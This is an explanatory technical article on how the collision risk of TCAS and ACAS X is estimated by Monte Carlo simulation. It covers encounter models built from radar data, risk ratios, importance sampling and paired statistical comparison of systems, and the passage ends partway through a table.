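# Monte Carlo Encounter Simulation of ACAS X and of the Neural Networks That Compress Its Tables

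## Collision avoidance systems and how their risk is measured

An airborne collision avoidance system tracks nearby aircraft, predicts whether any will come dangerously close, and orders a manoeuvre to keep the aircraft apart. Large airliners today carry the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System, or TCAS. Engineers developed its successor, the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X, or ACAS X, largely by testing it in millions of simulated encounters. An encounter is a short stretch of flight, typically a minute or less, in which two aircraft come close to each other. The drone version, ACAS Xu, stores its horizontal decisions in tables too large for certified avionics, and researchers have trained neural networks to replace them. Comparing the safety of a network with that of its table involves measuring very rare events, so the result depends heavily on which events are counted.

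### The last layer of separation

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss et al., 2025) describes three layers that keep aircraft apart. Strategic separation relies on planning. For example, eastbound flights take odd altitudes and westbound flights take even ones. Tactical separation happens during the flight. Air traffic controllers normally keep aircraft three to five miles apart laterally or 1,000 ft apart vertically (Kuchar and Drumm, 2007, *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*), and in less structured airspace pilots watch for other aircraft and steer clear of them. Collision avoidance covers the cases in which planning, controllers and eyesight have all failed. It acts mostly in the final minute before a possible collision, so it runs independently of the ground and alerts the crew directly.

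Mid-air collisions above San Diego in 1978 and Cerritos, California, in 1986 led the US Congress to require a collision avoidance system on large passenger aircraft, and the first commercial TCAS units flew in 1990. International rules now require such a system on turbine aircraft with more than 19 passenger seats or a take-off weight above 5,700 kg. The protection is still incomplete. In January 2025 a regional jet and a US Army helicopter collided half a mile from Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people on board the two aircraft. The US National Transportation Safety Board listed several safety issues in *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), including extensive reliance on pilots' own eyes and gaps in the collision avoidance technology available to both aircraft. Katz and colleagues write that TCAS performed as intended in that accident. By design it orders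 no manoeuvres within about 1,000 ft of the ground, where needless alerts are common and an ordered manoeuvre could bring the aircraft too close to terrain.

### From TCAS to ACAS X

TCAS II, the version that orders manoeuvres, queries the transponders of nearby aircraft about once a second. Each reply contains the aircraft's altitude, and the delay of the reply gives its distance. TCAS then assumes that both aircraft keep their present velocity. Distance divided by closing speed gives the time to closest approach, so an intruder (the aircraft to avoid) that is 3 nautical miles away and closing at 360 knots is 30 seconds away. If that time and the projected altitude gap both fall below set thresholds, TCAS issues a resolution advisory, which is a manoeuvre for the crew to fly, 15 to 35 seconds before the predicted collision, depending on altitude. All TCAS advisories are vertical, because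 the system measures the intruder's bearing too coarsely to choose between a left and a right turn. To choose an advisory, the logic projects a climb and a descent for the ownship, the aircraft that carries the system. Each projection assumes that the pilot reacts after five seconds and then accelerates at a quarter of a g to 1,500 ft per minute. The logic picks the direction that gives more vertical separation, then the gentlest advisory in that direction that still leaves a required gap, for instance 400 ft. If the intruder also has TCAS, the two systems coordinate over a data link so that one aircraft goes up and the other down.

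Many hand-written rules surround this core, and they can fail when people do not behave as the rules assume. On 1 July 2002 a Russian Tu-154 and a Boeing 757 cargo jet, both with working TCAS, collided over Überlingen in Germany, and 71 people died. TCAS had ordered the Tu-154 to climb and the 757 to descend, but a controller had told the Tu-154 to descend, and its crew followed the controller. The aircraft needed a reversal, a change of an advisory to the opposite direction during one encounter. Kuchar and Drumm explain that TCAS did not issue one because it computed the Tu-154's future path as if its crew were obeying the climb order, and so predicted adequate separation until the last few seconds. Giving the 757 priority in the coordination would probably not have helped, because another rule blocked reversals while the aircraft were within 100 ft of each other in altitude, as these two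 were throughout.

Repairing such rules is slow. Kochenderfer, Chryssanthacopoulos and colleagues (2010) reported in *Model-Based Optimization of Airborne Collision Avoidance Logic* that correcting one part of the logic had unexpected effects in others. The study came from MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which did much of the work on both systems. They proposed that engineers write down models of aircraft, sensors and pilots, and let a computer work out the best advisory for every situation. ACAS X grew out of that idea. It replaces the rules with a score table, computed in advance by optimisation, that gives each possible advisory a score in each discretised state. In flight, the system looks up its current state and issues the advisory with the best score.

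ACAS X is a family of systems. ACAS Xa is for airliners and chooses from the same vertical advisories as TCAS. ACAS Xu is for drones, many of which cannot climb or descend as quickly as a jet. It therefore combines gentler vertical advisories with horizontal ones, which are instructions to turn. ACAS sXu does the same for smaller drones, and ACAS Xr will provide collision avoidance for helicopters and other rotorcraft.

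### Why flight tests cannot measure the risk

Katz and colleagues estimate that jet transports now have about one mid-air collision in every 650 million flight hours. The world's fleet flies a little over 75 million hours a year, so that rate amounts to one collision worldwide every eight or nine years. A hundred test aircraft flying continuously would need more than 700 years to accumulate 650 million hours, and a single accident in that time would hardly distinguish a good system from a mediocre one. The accident rate also does not isolate the contribution of TCAS, the last layer of protection, because controllers and flight planning prevent most conflicts long before TCAS has to act.

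The two main developmental flight tests of ACAS Xa comprised 279 scripted encounters, all with geometries that kept the aircraft safely apart. The tests exposed performance problems and provided pilots' opinions of the alerts and data for checking the simulators. To estimate the probability of a collision, engineers instead use Monte Carlo simulation, in which they draw a very large number of random cases and count the outcomes. According to *A Comprehensive Aircraft Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2008), a flight test covers a few situations, while a simulation typically covers millions. The cases come from an encounter model, a probability distribution over encounters that is fitted to recorded traffic.

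Kuchar and Drumm describe how Lincoln Laboratory's TCAS simulator runs an encounter. Both aircraft start on the paths that the encounter model scripted. The simulator adds sensor noise and passes the result to the same TCAS code that flies in real aircraft. When the code issues an advisory, a model of the pilot takes over from the script. It waits, then climbs or descends, and the aircraft's new position becomes part of the next input to TCAS. A test with this feedback is called a closed loop. One could also check a system by giving it a long list of situations and marking each answer right or wrong. That takes less computation, but it cannot show whether a poor advisory does any harm, which matters a great deal for the neural networks. The system may correct the advisory a second later, or the manoeuvre may carry the aircraft into a state where the next advisory is worse.

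Simulation was already fast enough in 2007, when the laboratory's computing cluster ran a million encounters in about three and a half hours.

### Near mid-air collisions and the risk ratio

The simulators count near mid-air collisions (NMACs), in which two aircraft are within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically at the same moment. They don't count actual collisions because they treat each aircraft as a point, and two points practically never touch. Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues (2020) traced the history of the NMAC definition in *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems*. Before a TCAS safety study set the two thresholds in 1983, researchers used anything from 250 ft to about 1,500 ft. The 1983 thresholds mainly reflected the size of the aircraft that would carry TCAS and, to a lesser degree, the coarse steps in which altimeters reported height.

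Lincoln Laboratory's analysts estimate collision risk by multiplying NMAC risk by about 10%. This figure is more an upper bound than a measurement, since it rests on what Weinert and colleagues call a historical assumption that crewed aircraft experience at least ten NMACs for every collision. This uncertainty mostly doesn't affect comparisons between systems, because the factor cancels in a ratio of two NMAC probabilities, provided that the NMACs that remain with each system are about equally likely to be collisions. The assumption fails for small drones, because two aircraft with 15 ft wingspans can pass well within 500 ft of each other with little chance of touching. ACAS sXu therefore needs a smaller NMAC volume, while ACAS Xa and ACAS Xu keep the standard one.

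The division gives the central safety measure, the risk ratio:

risk ratio = P(NMAC with the system) ÷ P(NMAC without it), over the same encounters.

A risk ratio of 0 means that the system prevents every NMAC, 1 means that it makes no difference, and anything above 1 means that the aircraft would be safer without it. The standard estimates for TCAS come from *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (2009), by Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar. They drew 500,000 encounters from a model of US traffic and simulated each with several combinations of equipment and pilot behaviour. Without TCAS, about 3 encounters in 1,000 ended in an NMAC. TCAS cut that risk by a factor of about 8 when one aircraft carried it (a risk ratio of about 0.125), and by a factor of about 62 when both carried it and both crews obeyed its instructions (about 0.016). The table applies the exact percentages for version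 7.1 to a million encounters.

| Equipment and response | Risk ratio | NMACs per million encounters |
|---|---|---|
| No TCAS | 100% | about 3,000 |
| One aircraft has TCAS, its crew obeys | 12.29% | about 370 |
| Both have TCAS, one crew ignores it | 9.61% | about 290 |
| Both have TCAS, both crews obey | 1.59% | about 48 |

If 10% of NMACs are collisions, those 48 NMACs correspond to at most five collisions, compared with 300 without TCAS. The last row also shows why large samples are needed. A count of 48 has a random error of about 14%, so even with a million encounters drawn by plain random sampling, it would be hard to distinguish two good systems that differ by a few per cent.

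The numerator and denominator of a risk ratio must come from the same encounters, because the ratio depends on the traffic as well as on the system. Against an intruder without TCAS, TCAS version 7.1 had a risk ratio of 12.29% in the US encounter model and 22.1% in an older European one. Espindle and colleagues attribute much of the gap to vertical manoeuvres, which are harder for TCAS to track. Between 60% and 75% of the aircraft in the US encounters flew level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European ones. The risk per flight hour also depends on how often encounters happen, which the risk ratio does not measure. Encounters were about seven times as frequent in the US data as in the European data.

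Because the simulator flies each encounter both with and without the system, analysts can split the remaining NMACs by cause. An unresolved NMAC occurs in both runs, which means the system failed to prevent it. An induced NMAC occurs only in the run with the system, when an advisory moves an aircraft that would otherwise have passed safely. When both crews obey their advisories, the 1.59% is made up of 1.28% unresolved and 0.31% induced, or roughly 38 and 9 of the 48 NMACs in the table. If one crew ignores its advisory, the unresolved part grows about fourfold, to 5.34%, and the induced part about fourteenfold, to 4.27%. Late responses have a similar effect. In simulations of TCAS on the Global Hawk, a large military drone with a remote pilot, risk ratios rose sharply once the response took longer than 10 to 15 seconds, and Kuchar and Drumm warn that with long enough delays TCAS may create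 more risk than it removes.

### Reading risk together with alerts

A low risk ratio is easy to achieve if nothing else matters. In the US model, 997 of every 1,000 encounters end without an NMAC when neither aircraft has a collision avoidance system. A system that ordered a manoeuvre in every encounter might prevent most of the other three NMACs, but it would also send hundreds of crews into unnecessary climbs and descents, and no airline would keep it switched on. A system that never alerts causes no nuisance, but its risk ratio is exactly 1. Every usable design lies between these extremes, so the 2010 Lincoln Laboratory study treated the problem as a trade-off between limiting alerts and preventing collisions.

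The second measure is therefore the alert rate, P(Alert), which is the share of simulated encounters in which the system issues at least one advisory. If a new system has a lower risk ratio but a higher alert rate, it may be safer only because it alerts more often. Since the alert rate counts each encounter only once, however many advisories the system issues, analysts also count reversals, split advisories (alerts that stop too early and have to start again in the same encounter), and advisories that send an aircraft through the intruder's altitude. Any of these can be right in a given case, as a reversal would have been at Überlingen, but pilots lose trust in a system that produces many of them.

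That loss of trust also increases the risk. Lincoln Laboratory monitored the airspace around Boston from June 2005 to January 2006 and recorded 1,725 advisory events, about one in every 116 flight hours. Some occurred on the approaches to two parallel runways, where pilots in clear weather can see each other and don't need an advisory. Kuchar and Drumm compared the crews' reactions to climb advisories with the five-second, 1,500-ft-per-minute response that TCAS assumes. Only 13% met it. Another 63% moved in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly, and 24% moved the opposite way, some of them probably because they could see the other aircraft and judged the advisory unnecessary. The factor of 62 applies only if every crew obeys promptly. Fewer needless alerts might lead more crews to do so, but a simulation with perfectly obedient pilots leaves out that gain in safety.

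## Encounter models built from radar data, and how they are sampled

A risk ratio depends on the simulated traffic, so analysts need encounters that resemble real ones. Recorded encounters are the most realistic, but too few of them are NMACs for replaying them to be enough. Kochenderfer and colleagues instead use the recordings to estimate how often aircraft near each other climb, turn, change speed and pass at various distances, then draw millions of new encounters from those estimates.

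### The models behind the TCAS mandates

MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, developed the first encounter model for TCAS in 1984, from 1,683 encounters at 12 radar sites. The model supported the US rule that large airliners must carry TCAS. *Airspace Encounter Models for Conventional and Unconventional Aircraft* (Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues, 2009) traces this history and notes that the model covered only vertical motion. That was enough to study the altitude changes that TCAS orders, but simulated intruders could not turn towards the ownship. The International Civil Aviation Organization and Eurocontrol, the European air traffic agency, later added horizontal motion in the models that supported the worldwide mandates. Their data were still sparse, and one model drew on 2,387 encounters from six radars.

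Even the latest of these models, from 2006, allowed each aircraft only one turn and one vertical acceleration per encounter, each with a randomly drawn start time, duration and size. An aircraft could go from level flight into a descent, but it could not then start to climb. Radar tracks showed that real aircraft often manoeuvre several times in one encounter, which makes them harder to avoid. A collision avoidance system estimates an intruder's vertical speed from past altitude reports, so its estimate lags after every change. A test with at most one change per encounter produces this lag less often than real traffic does.

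The older models also concentrated on aircraft in contact with air traffic control, so they left out aircraft without transponders and encounters between light aircraft whose pilots navigate and avoid traffic by eye. Both kinds of aircraft matter a great deal for a drone, which has no pilot on board to look for them. In 2006 the US Federal Aviation Administration, the Department of Defense and the Department of Homeland Security asked Lincoln Laboratory for new models to fill these gaps.

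### Encounters with and without a controller

The laboratory built separate models for two kinds of encounter. In a correlated encounter, both aircraft carry transponders and at least one is in contact with air traffic control. The controller may notice the conflict and give an instruction before a collision avoidance system intervenes, which makes the two flight paths statistically related. To capture that relation, the modellers have to record the two aircraft as a pair.

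In an uncorrelated encounter, two aircraft come near each other by chance. Either both pilots are flying under visual flight rules without help from a controller, or one aircraft has no transponder. The two paths are independent until a pilot sees the other aircraft or a system issues an alert, so modellers can record aircraft individually and pair them at random.

The transponder code is a good clue to whether a pilot was talking to a controller, which radar data do not show. US pilots who fly visually without a controller's service normally set the code 1200, while controllers assign an individual code to each aircraft they handle. The correlated model therefore covers pairs in which at least one aircraft had an individual code. A drone may meet both kinds of traffic, so a full evaluation of its collision avoidance system needs both models. MIT Lincoln Laboratory's public catalogue lists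 newer versions of both, from 2013 and 2018, along with later models for drones, air ambulances and airport approaches.

### Finding encounters in radar tracks

In *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System*, Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues (2008) describe building the correlated model from data that they collected from more than 120 US radars between December 2007 and August 2008. The data covered about 21 million flight hours by aircraft with individual codes and nearly 3 million by aircraft with code 1200. Software joined each radar's reports into tracks, then merged the tracks that belonged to the same aircraft.

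A filter searched these tracks for pairs that might have set off a collision avoidance system. It imitated the threat test in TCAS, with looser conditions. If r is the horizontal distance between the aircraft and a is the altitude gap, a pair passed when both of these lines were true at the same moment:

(r − D) ÷ horizontal closing speed ≤ T, or r ≤ D

a ÷ vertical closing speed ≤ T, or a ≤ Z

The thresholds change with altitude. Between about 9,500 and 19,500 ft, T is 30 seconds, D is 0.8 nautical miles and Z is 750 ft. The filter is designed to catch more pairs than TCAS would alert on, because induced NMACs start from safe encounters and a model containing only dangerous ones could not be used to find them.

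The researchers checked the filter against 23 real TCAS advisories for which they had position reports from both aircraft. It found 20. Of the three misses, one happened at the edge of radar coverage, one involved aircraft 5 nautical miles apart, and one involved an aircraft that switched off its transponder as it joined a formation.

| Stage | Encounters left |
|---|---|
| Coarse search | 5,156,995 |
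| Threat test and data quality checks | 943,386 |
| After removing pairs in which both aircraft had code 1200 | 599,794 |
| After removing special use airspace, formation flights and parallel approaches | 411,867 |

The last step removed mostly encounters between aircraft whose pilots meant to fly close together, including 125,003 encounters in formation flight. Aircraft that were already following a TCAS advisory stayed in the data because the radar tracks did not show which aircraft these were.

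The raw tracks were too coarse for a model that updates aircraft positions every second. Radars detected each aircraft only every 5 to 12 seconds, and transponders reported altitude in steps of 100 ft. The researchers deleted impossible jumps, such as those implying ground speeds above 800 knots, then smoothed the tracks and interpolated a position for each second. They smoothed altitude over a longer period than horizontal position, since a 100 ft step would otherwise look like a sudden climb.

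The researchers extracted 16 variables from each pair of aircraft. Six describe the encounter as a whole at the moment of closest approach, when the horizontal distance is smallest: the altitude layer, the airspace class, the angle between the two headings, whether the lower aircraft is ahead of or behind the higher one, and the horizontal and vertical miss distances. The other ten are five variables for each aircraft: transponder code type, airspeed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate. The researchers sorted every value into a bin. Vertical rate, for instance, has nine bins, from descents faster than 3,000 ft per minute to climbs faster than 3,000 ft per minute.

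### Choosing a Bayesian network

The variables depend on one another. Aircraft rarely combine a fast climb with a fast turn, and aircraft at high altitude tend to fly faster. Drawing each variable independently would produce unrealistic flights. Counting how often each combination occurs would not work either, because the bins allow about 450 billion combinations and the data contain only 411,867 encounters, so nearly every count would be zero.

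A Bayesian network keeps the important dependencies and drops the rest. It is a diagram with one node for each variable and arrows between some of them. An arrow runs from a variable, the parent, to one whose probabilities depend on it. Each variable has a table of probabilities for every combination of its parents' values, and the probability of a complete encounter is the product of the matching entries:

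P(x₁, …, x₁₆) = P(x₁ | parents of x₁) × … × P(x₁₆ | parents of x₁₆)

To decide which arrows to include, Kochenderfer and colleagues compared networks by a Bayesian score. It measures how probable the recorded data would be under a given set of arrows, averaged over all the probabilities that the tables could contain. For one row of a table with K bins, if the bins hold N₁ to N_K cases and N cases in total, that average is

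(K − 1)! × N₁! × … × N_K! ÷ (N + K − 1)!

The score is the product of this quantity over every row of every table. It limits the number of arrows because each arrow adds rows, which lower the score unless the dependence is strong enough to make up for them. Suppose five of ten aircraft are climbing and five are level. With no parent, the table has one row, and its score is 5! × 5! ÷ 11!, or 1/2,772. An arrow from altitude layer, with five aircraft in a low layer and five in a high one, splits the table into two rows. If all the low aircraft are climbing and all the high ones are level, each row scores 1/6, and the product rises to 1/36. If three of the low aircraft and two of the high ones are climbing, each row scores 1/60, and the product falls to 1/3,600.

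There are too many possible networks to score them all, so the researchers used a search program, allowed each variable at most five parents, and fixed a broad order for the variables: airspace, aircraft type, motion, then the geometry at closest approach. The table lists the candidate networks they reported for the starting values of an encounter, with their scores. Higher scores are better, and because they are natural logarithms, a difference of 10 means a factor of about 22,000.

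| Arrows | Table entries (parameters) | Log score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 83 | −7,259,201 |
| 25 | 1,865 | −6,817,114 |
| 27 | 5,203 | −6,779,843 |
| 29 | 6,877 | −6,776,640 |
| 41 | 24,751 | −6,760,017 |

Another network, a dynamic Bayesian network, gives the probabilities of each aircraft's turn rate and vertical rate in the next second from the present values. The next vertical rate depends on the present vertical rate and the altitude layer. The next turn rate depends on the present turn rate, the layer and the new vertical rate. Because the simulation samples new rates every second, an aircraft can manoeuvre any number of times, which removes the main restriction of the older models.

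Adding more arrows to the network did not help. The chosen network has 10 arrows and 7,200 parameters. A version that also accounted for airspeed had 43,200 parameters and scored lower than a simple one with 288. The chosen network has no arrows between the two aircraft, so any correlation between them comes from the starting values and the miss distances. After the start, the model draws each aircraft's manoeuvres independently of the other's.

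To check the model, the researchers compared simulated encounters with the radar data on features that were not variables in the model. The two aircraft crossed in altitude in 12.5% of the radar encounters and 11.4% of 10,000 simulated ones. Encounters in which the aircraft were already very close 40 seconds before closest approach made up 0.34% of the radar encounters and 0.56% of the simulated ones. The agreement is good for common events but looser for this rare type, which TCAS handles less well.

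### Uncorrelated encounters

The uncorrelated model needs data on only one aircraft at a time. Kochenderfer, Kuchar and colleagues (2008) built the first version in *Preliminary Uncorrelated Encounter Model of the National Airspace System* from a week of traffic using transponder code 1200, about 78,000 flight hours. It has six variables: airspace class, altitude layer, airspeed, acceleration, turn rate and vertical rate. These aircraft also represent similar light aircraft without transponders, because a plain radar echo usually gives no altitude. Gliders and balloons fly too differently to be represented this way, so the laboratory built nine separate models for them from more than 96,000 satellite navigation tracks, many of which pilots had uploaded to hobby websites.

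To create an encounter, the simulator draws the motion of two aircraft and places the intruder at a random point on the surface of an imaginary cylinder around the ownship. It rejects the draw unless the intruder is moving into the cylinder. An intruder on the top surface, for example, must be descending relative to the ownship. The simulator then runs both aircraft forward until they have an NMAC or the intruder leaves the cylinder. The miss distance results from the run, whereas the correlated model draws it at the start along with other variables.

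### Drawing one encounter by hand

A reader can begin sampling a correlated encounter by hand from the count tables that Kochenderfer and colleagues print. The reader samples the variables in the order the arrows give, so that each variable's parents already have values.

The first draw determines whether the lower aircraft passes ahead of or behind the higher one. It passed ahead in 206,529 recorded encounters and behind in 205,338, so the two outcomes are almost equally likely. In this example, the draw gives "ahead". The second draw determines the altitude layer. Just under half of all encounters fall in the lowest layer, between 1,000 and 3,000 ft above the ground, and about 7% fall between 10,000 and 18,000 ft. In this example, the draw gives the 10,000 to 18,000 ft layer.

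The airspace class depends on the layer. In this layer, the counts are 899 for class B (the airspace around the busiest airports), 12 for class C, 0 for class D and 27,293 for all other airspace. The model adds 1 to each count so that a combination missing from the radar data remains possible. The probability of other airspace is therefore 27,294 ÷ 28,208, or 96.8%, and the probability of class D is 1 in 28,208.

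The tables for the other starting values are in a separate data file, so the rest of this example uses plausible values from the model's bins. The higher aircraft is the ownship, and it is the only one with a collision avoidance system.

| Variable, in order of drawing | Parents | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Ownship's code | Layer, airspace | Individual |
| Ownship's vertical rate | Layer, ownship's code | −1,500 ft/min |
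| Intruder's code | Layer, airspace, ownship's code | Individual |
| Intruder's vertical rate | Layer, intruder's code, ownship's vertical rate | 0 |
| Vertical miss distance | Layer, both vertical rates | 80 ft |
| Intruder's airspeed | Layer, intruder's code and vertical rate | 400 knots |
| Ownship's airspeed | Layer, ownship's code and vertical rate, intruder's airspeed | 300 knots |
| Horizontal miss distance | Layer, both airspeeds, vertical miss distance | 300 ft |
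| Accelerations and turn rates | Mainly the aircraft's own speed and vertical rate | 0 |
| Angle between headings | Both airspeeds | 90° |

The model selects a bin and then draws a value within it. The ownship's vertical rate, for example, comes from the bin for descents of 1,000 to 2,000 ft per minute. If the bin includes zero, as the one for near-level flight does, the model uses exactly zero.

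The dynamic network now draws the vertical rate for each following second. The radar data for this layer contain 85,248 one-second steps that began with the higher aircraft in the same descent bin. The aircraft stayed in the bin in 82,260 of them, moved to a gentler descent in 2,349 and moved to a steeper one in 639. The chance of staying is about 96.5% per second, but only about 24% over 40 seconds, compared with about 86% for level flight in the same layer. Each second, the model also has about a 5% chance of resampling the rate within the same bin. In this example, the ownship descends at 1,500 ft per minute for 30 seconds and then at 600 ft per minute.

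Finally, the simulator places the aircraft by working out each flight path separately, then shifting and rotating the paths to match the sampled geometry. The model normally covers 40 seconds before closest approach and 10 seconds after. If the ownship is flying north and the intruder east, the intruder must be 240 ft ahead and 180 ft to the right at closest approach to give the required distance of 300 ft. Forty seconds earlier, the two aircraft were about 5.6 nautical miles apart and the ownship was 930 ft higher. When two aircraft are closing slowly, 40 seconds may leave the system too little time to act, so the simulator starts such encounters earlier.

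### Flying the encounter

Without a collision avoidance system, the aircraft in this encounter pass within 300 ft horizontally and 80 ft vertically, which counts as an NMAC. The simulator then reruns the encounter with the system on, in a closed loop of sensor reports, advisory, pilot response and new positions.

In an example encounter, 30 seconds before closest approach, the intruder is level at its sampled altitude of 14,040 ft and the ownship is descending through 14,720 ft. The true gap is 680 ft, but the intruder's transponder rounds its altitude to 14,000 ft, so the system computes 720 ft. The simulator also adds errors in range and bearing. Katz and colleagues note that bearing errors persist from one measurement to the next, so a simulator that drew an independent error each time would let the system average the errors out too easily.

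If the system is TCAS, it projects the descent in a straight line. At 25 ft per second, the ownship would lose 750 ft in 30 seconds and pass 30 ft below the intruder's reported altitude, so TCAS alerts. Limiting the descent to 500 ft per minute would leave less than 400 ft of separation, while levelling off would leave about 555 ft, so levelling off is the gentlest advisory that meets a 400 ft requirement.

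The pilot model waits five seconds, during which the ownship descends another 125 ft. It then levels off at a quarter of a g, losing about 40 ft more. From that point the advisory overrides the vertical rate from the encounter model. The intruder has no collision avoidance system and continues on its scripted path. The aircraft pass about 515 ft apart vertically, avoiding the NMAC. If the pilot had waited 15 seconds, the gap would have been about 265 ft. A pilot who ignored the advisory would have followed the original path to the NMAC.

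The simulator repeats the cycle as the aircraft move, so the system can strengthen, weaken or reverse its advisory. When the encounter ends, the simulator records whether there was an NMAC and which advisories the system issued, then draws the next encounter.

### How precise is the estimate?

Let xᵢ be 1 if encounter i ends in an NMAC and 0 if it does not. After N encounters, the estimate of P(NMAC) is the average:

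P(NMAC) ≈ (x₁ + x₂ + … + x_N) ÷ N

The estimate's standard error, the typical size of its random error, is √(P(1 − P) ÷ N), where P is the true probability. When P is small, the standard error as a fraction of P is close to 1 ÷ √(NP). Since NP is the expected number of NMACs, this fraction depends almost entirely on how many NMACs the simulation produces.

If a system has a risk ratio of 5% in traffic where 3 encounters in 1,000 would otherwise end in an NMAC, P(NMAC) with the system is 0.00015. One million encounters would then yield about 150 NMACs, with a relative error of 1 ÷ √150, or about 8%. Repeated runs of a million encounters would usually give counts between about 125 and 175 from sampling variation alone.

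Telling two similar systems apart takes far more encounters. If one system is 5% safer than the other and each is tested on its own random set of encounters, the expected difference between their NMAC counts is about 0.05NP, with a standard error of about √(2NP). The expected difference reaches two standard errors when NP is about 3,000, which takes about 20 million encounters for each system. Even then, the measured difference would fall below that threshold about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 40 million encounters for each system.

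Analysts can convert an NMAC probability per encounter to a rate per flight hour by multiplying it by the frequency of encounters. Kochenderfer and colleagues estimated about one encounter every 48 flight hours for aircraft with individual codes. With the probabilities above, this gives one NMAC in about 16,000 flight hours without a system and one in about 320,000 hours with it. Any error in the encounter frequency also affects these rates.

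### Importance sampling

Most encounters drawn directly from the model have wide miss distances, so very few become NMACs. Importance sampling draws dangerous encounters more often than they occur in real traffic and gives each one a smaller weight in the result.

In the procedure that Kochenderfer and colleagues describe, the simulator draws an encounter as usual, then replaces its horizontal and vertical miss distances, h and v. The new values come from probability densities f and g that favour small distances. If y stands for all the other variables and p for the density in the original model, the estimate becomes

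P(NMAC) ≈ (w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_Nx_N) ÷ N, where wᵢ = p(hᵢ, vᵢ | yᵢ) ÷ [f(hᵢ) × g(vᵢ)]

The weight is the density of those miss distances in the original model divided by their density in the new sampling scheme. If the new scheme draws an encounter 50 times as often as the original model would, that encounter counts for one fiftieth. The estimate remains correct on average as long as the scheme can produce every pair of miss distances that could lead to an NMAC.

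For a study of TCAS, the researchers suggested drawing 95% of horizontal miss distances evenly from 0 to 500 ft and the rest evenly from 500 ft to 3 nautical miles. Vertical miss distances follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 500 ft. About 17% of the encounters then end in an NMAC if no system intervenes, compared with about 0.3% under direct sampling.

The encounter drawn by hand above, with miss distances of 300 ft horizontally and 80 ft vertically, shows how a weight works. Suppose the original model gives a 6% chance of a vertical miss below 100 ft and, given that, a 6% chance of a horizontal miss below 0.1 nautical miles. The model's density at this point is (0.06 ÷ 100) × (0.06 ÷ 0.1) = 0.00036 per foot per nautical mile. The sampling density is about 0.0197 in the same units. The weight is the ratio of the first density to the second, 0.018, so an NMAC in this encounter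 adds 0.018 to the sum instead of 1.

If a system fails to prevent 5% of the potential NMACs, a million encounters from this scheme yield about 8,600 NMACs instead of 150. With equal weights, the relative error would fall from 8% to about 1%. In practice the weights w differ, and the relative error is roughly √(sum of w²) ÷ (sum of w), taken over the encounters that end in an NMAC. A few large weights can cancel much of the reduction in error.

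That danger is greater for ACAS Xu than for TCAS. TCAS orders only vertical manoeuvres, so it hardly changes the horizontal miss distance, and nearly all its NMACs come from encounters that the scheme samples heavily. ACAS Xu also orders turns, which can bring together two aircraft that would have passed 0.3 nautical miles apart, and the scheme rarely samples such encounters. If the original model gives a 30% chance of a horizontal miss between 0.1 and 0.5 nautical miles, and everything else stays as in the previous example, each of these encounters has a weight of about 15. One NMAC of this kind would count as much as 800 of the others, and a run might by chance contain none or several. Testing a system that orders turns requires a sampling scheme that covers wider miss distances more evenly.

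Choosing a good sampling scheme is generally difficult. Katz and colleagues describe the cross-entropy method as a systematic way to find one. The analyst runs a batch of encounters, moves the sampling distribution towards those that ended in NMACs, and repeats. A scheme that works well for estimating NMAC risk can still work poorly for estimating the alert rate, because nuisance alerts often come from aircraft that would have passed well apart, and the scheme samples few of those encounters.

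### Comparing two systems on the same encounters

The calculation that led to 20 million encounters assumed that each system flew a different set. If both fly the same set, much of the random error cancels, because an unusually dangerous sample raises both counts. The encounters in which both systems fail, or both succeed, do not help to decide which is safer. Only the others do. Let b be the number of encounters in which only system A has an NMAC, and c the number in which only system B has one. If the systems are equally safe, each of these b + c encounters is equally likely to count against either system, so the difference b − c has a standard error of √(b + c). The test statistic, which statisticians know from McNemar's test, is

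z = (b − c) ÷ √(b + c)

A value beyond about 2 in either direction would be unusual if the systems were equally safe. Here is an invented result for two million shared encounters:

| | B has an NMAC | B has no NMAC |
|---|---|---|
| **A has an NMAC** | 270 | 30 |
| **A has no NMAC** | 15 | 1,999,685 |

System A has 300 NMACs and system B has 285, which is 5% fewer. With separate sets of encounters, the standard error of the difference would be √(300 + 285), or about 24, so a difference of 15 could easily be due to chance. With shared encounters, only the 45 in which exactly one system has an NMAC contribute to the standard error, so z is 15 ÷ √45, or 2.2, which is fairly good evidence that B is safer. With this much overlap, about 1.5 million encounters are enough for the expected difference to reach the usual threshold for significance. Independent samples would require 20 million for each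 system.

Pairing helps most when the two systems fail in the same encounters. Systems with very different logic may fail in different encounters, and then pairing helps little. A neural network trained to copy a score table should mostly fail where the table fails, so pairing is especially useful for comparing the two. The simulator should also reuse the same sensor errors and pilot delays for both systems. Otherwise some outcomes will differ only because one pilot happened to react faster, and those encounters will increase b and c without reflecting any difference between the systems.

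Pairing also works with importance sampling. The analyst adds up the weights of the encounters in which only A fails, subtracts the weights of those in which only B fails, and divides by the square root of the sum of the squared weights. When all weights equal 1, this is the earlier formula. When b + c is very small, exact coin-toss probabilities are safer than the formula. For example, if only seven encounters have different outcomes for the two systems, A might fail in six of them and B in one. Seven fair coin tosses split 6 to 1 or more unevenly, in either direction, about one time in eight, yet the formula gives a z of 1.9, which looks close to convincing.

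## The ACAS X lookup tables and their tests against TCAS

Engineers build the ACAS X score table using a much simpler model of aircraft motion than the encounter models that test it. Kochenderfer and Chryssanthacopoulos (2011) described the method in *Robust Airborne Collision Avoidance through Dynamic Programming*, a Lincoln Laboratory report that also compared the resulting logic with TCAS. Their logic was a research prototype that issued only vertical advisories, but ACAS X uses the same approach.

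### Collision avoidance as a Markov decision process

The method treats an encounter as a Markov decision process. Such a process has a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the present state and action, and a cost for each state and action. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. Anything in the past that still matters must therefore be part of the state. The prototype describes an encounter with five variables:

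| Variable | Values in the table | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder's altitude relative to the ownship | −1,000 to 1,000 ft, in steps of 100 | 21 |
| Ownship's vertical rate | −2,500 to 2,500 ft/min, in steps of 250 | 21 |
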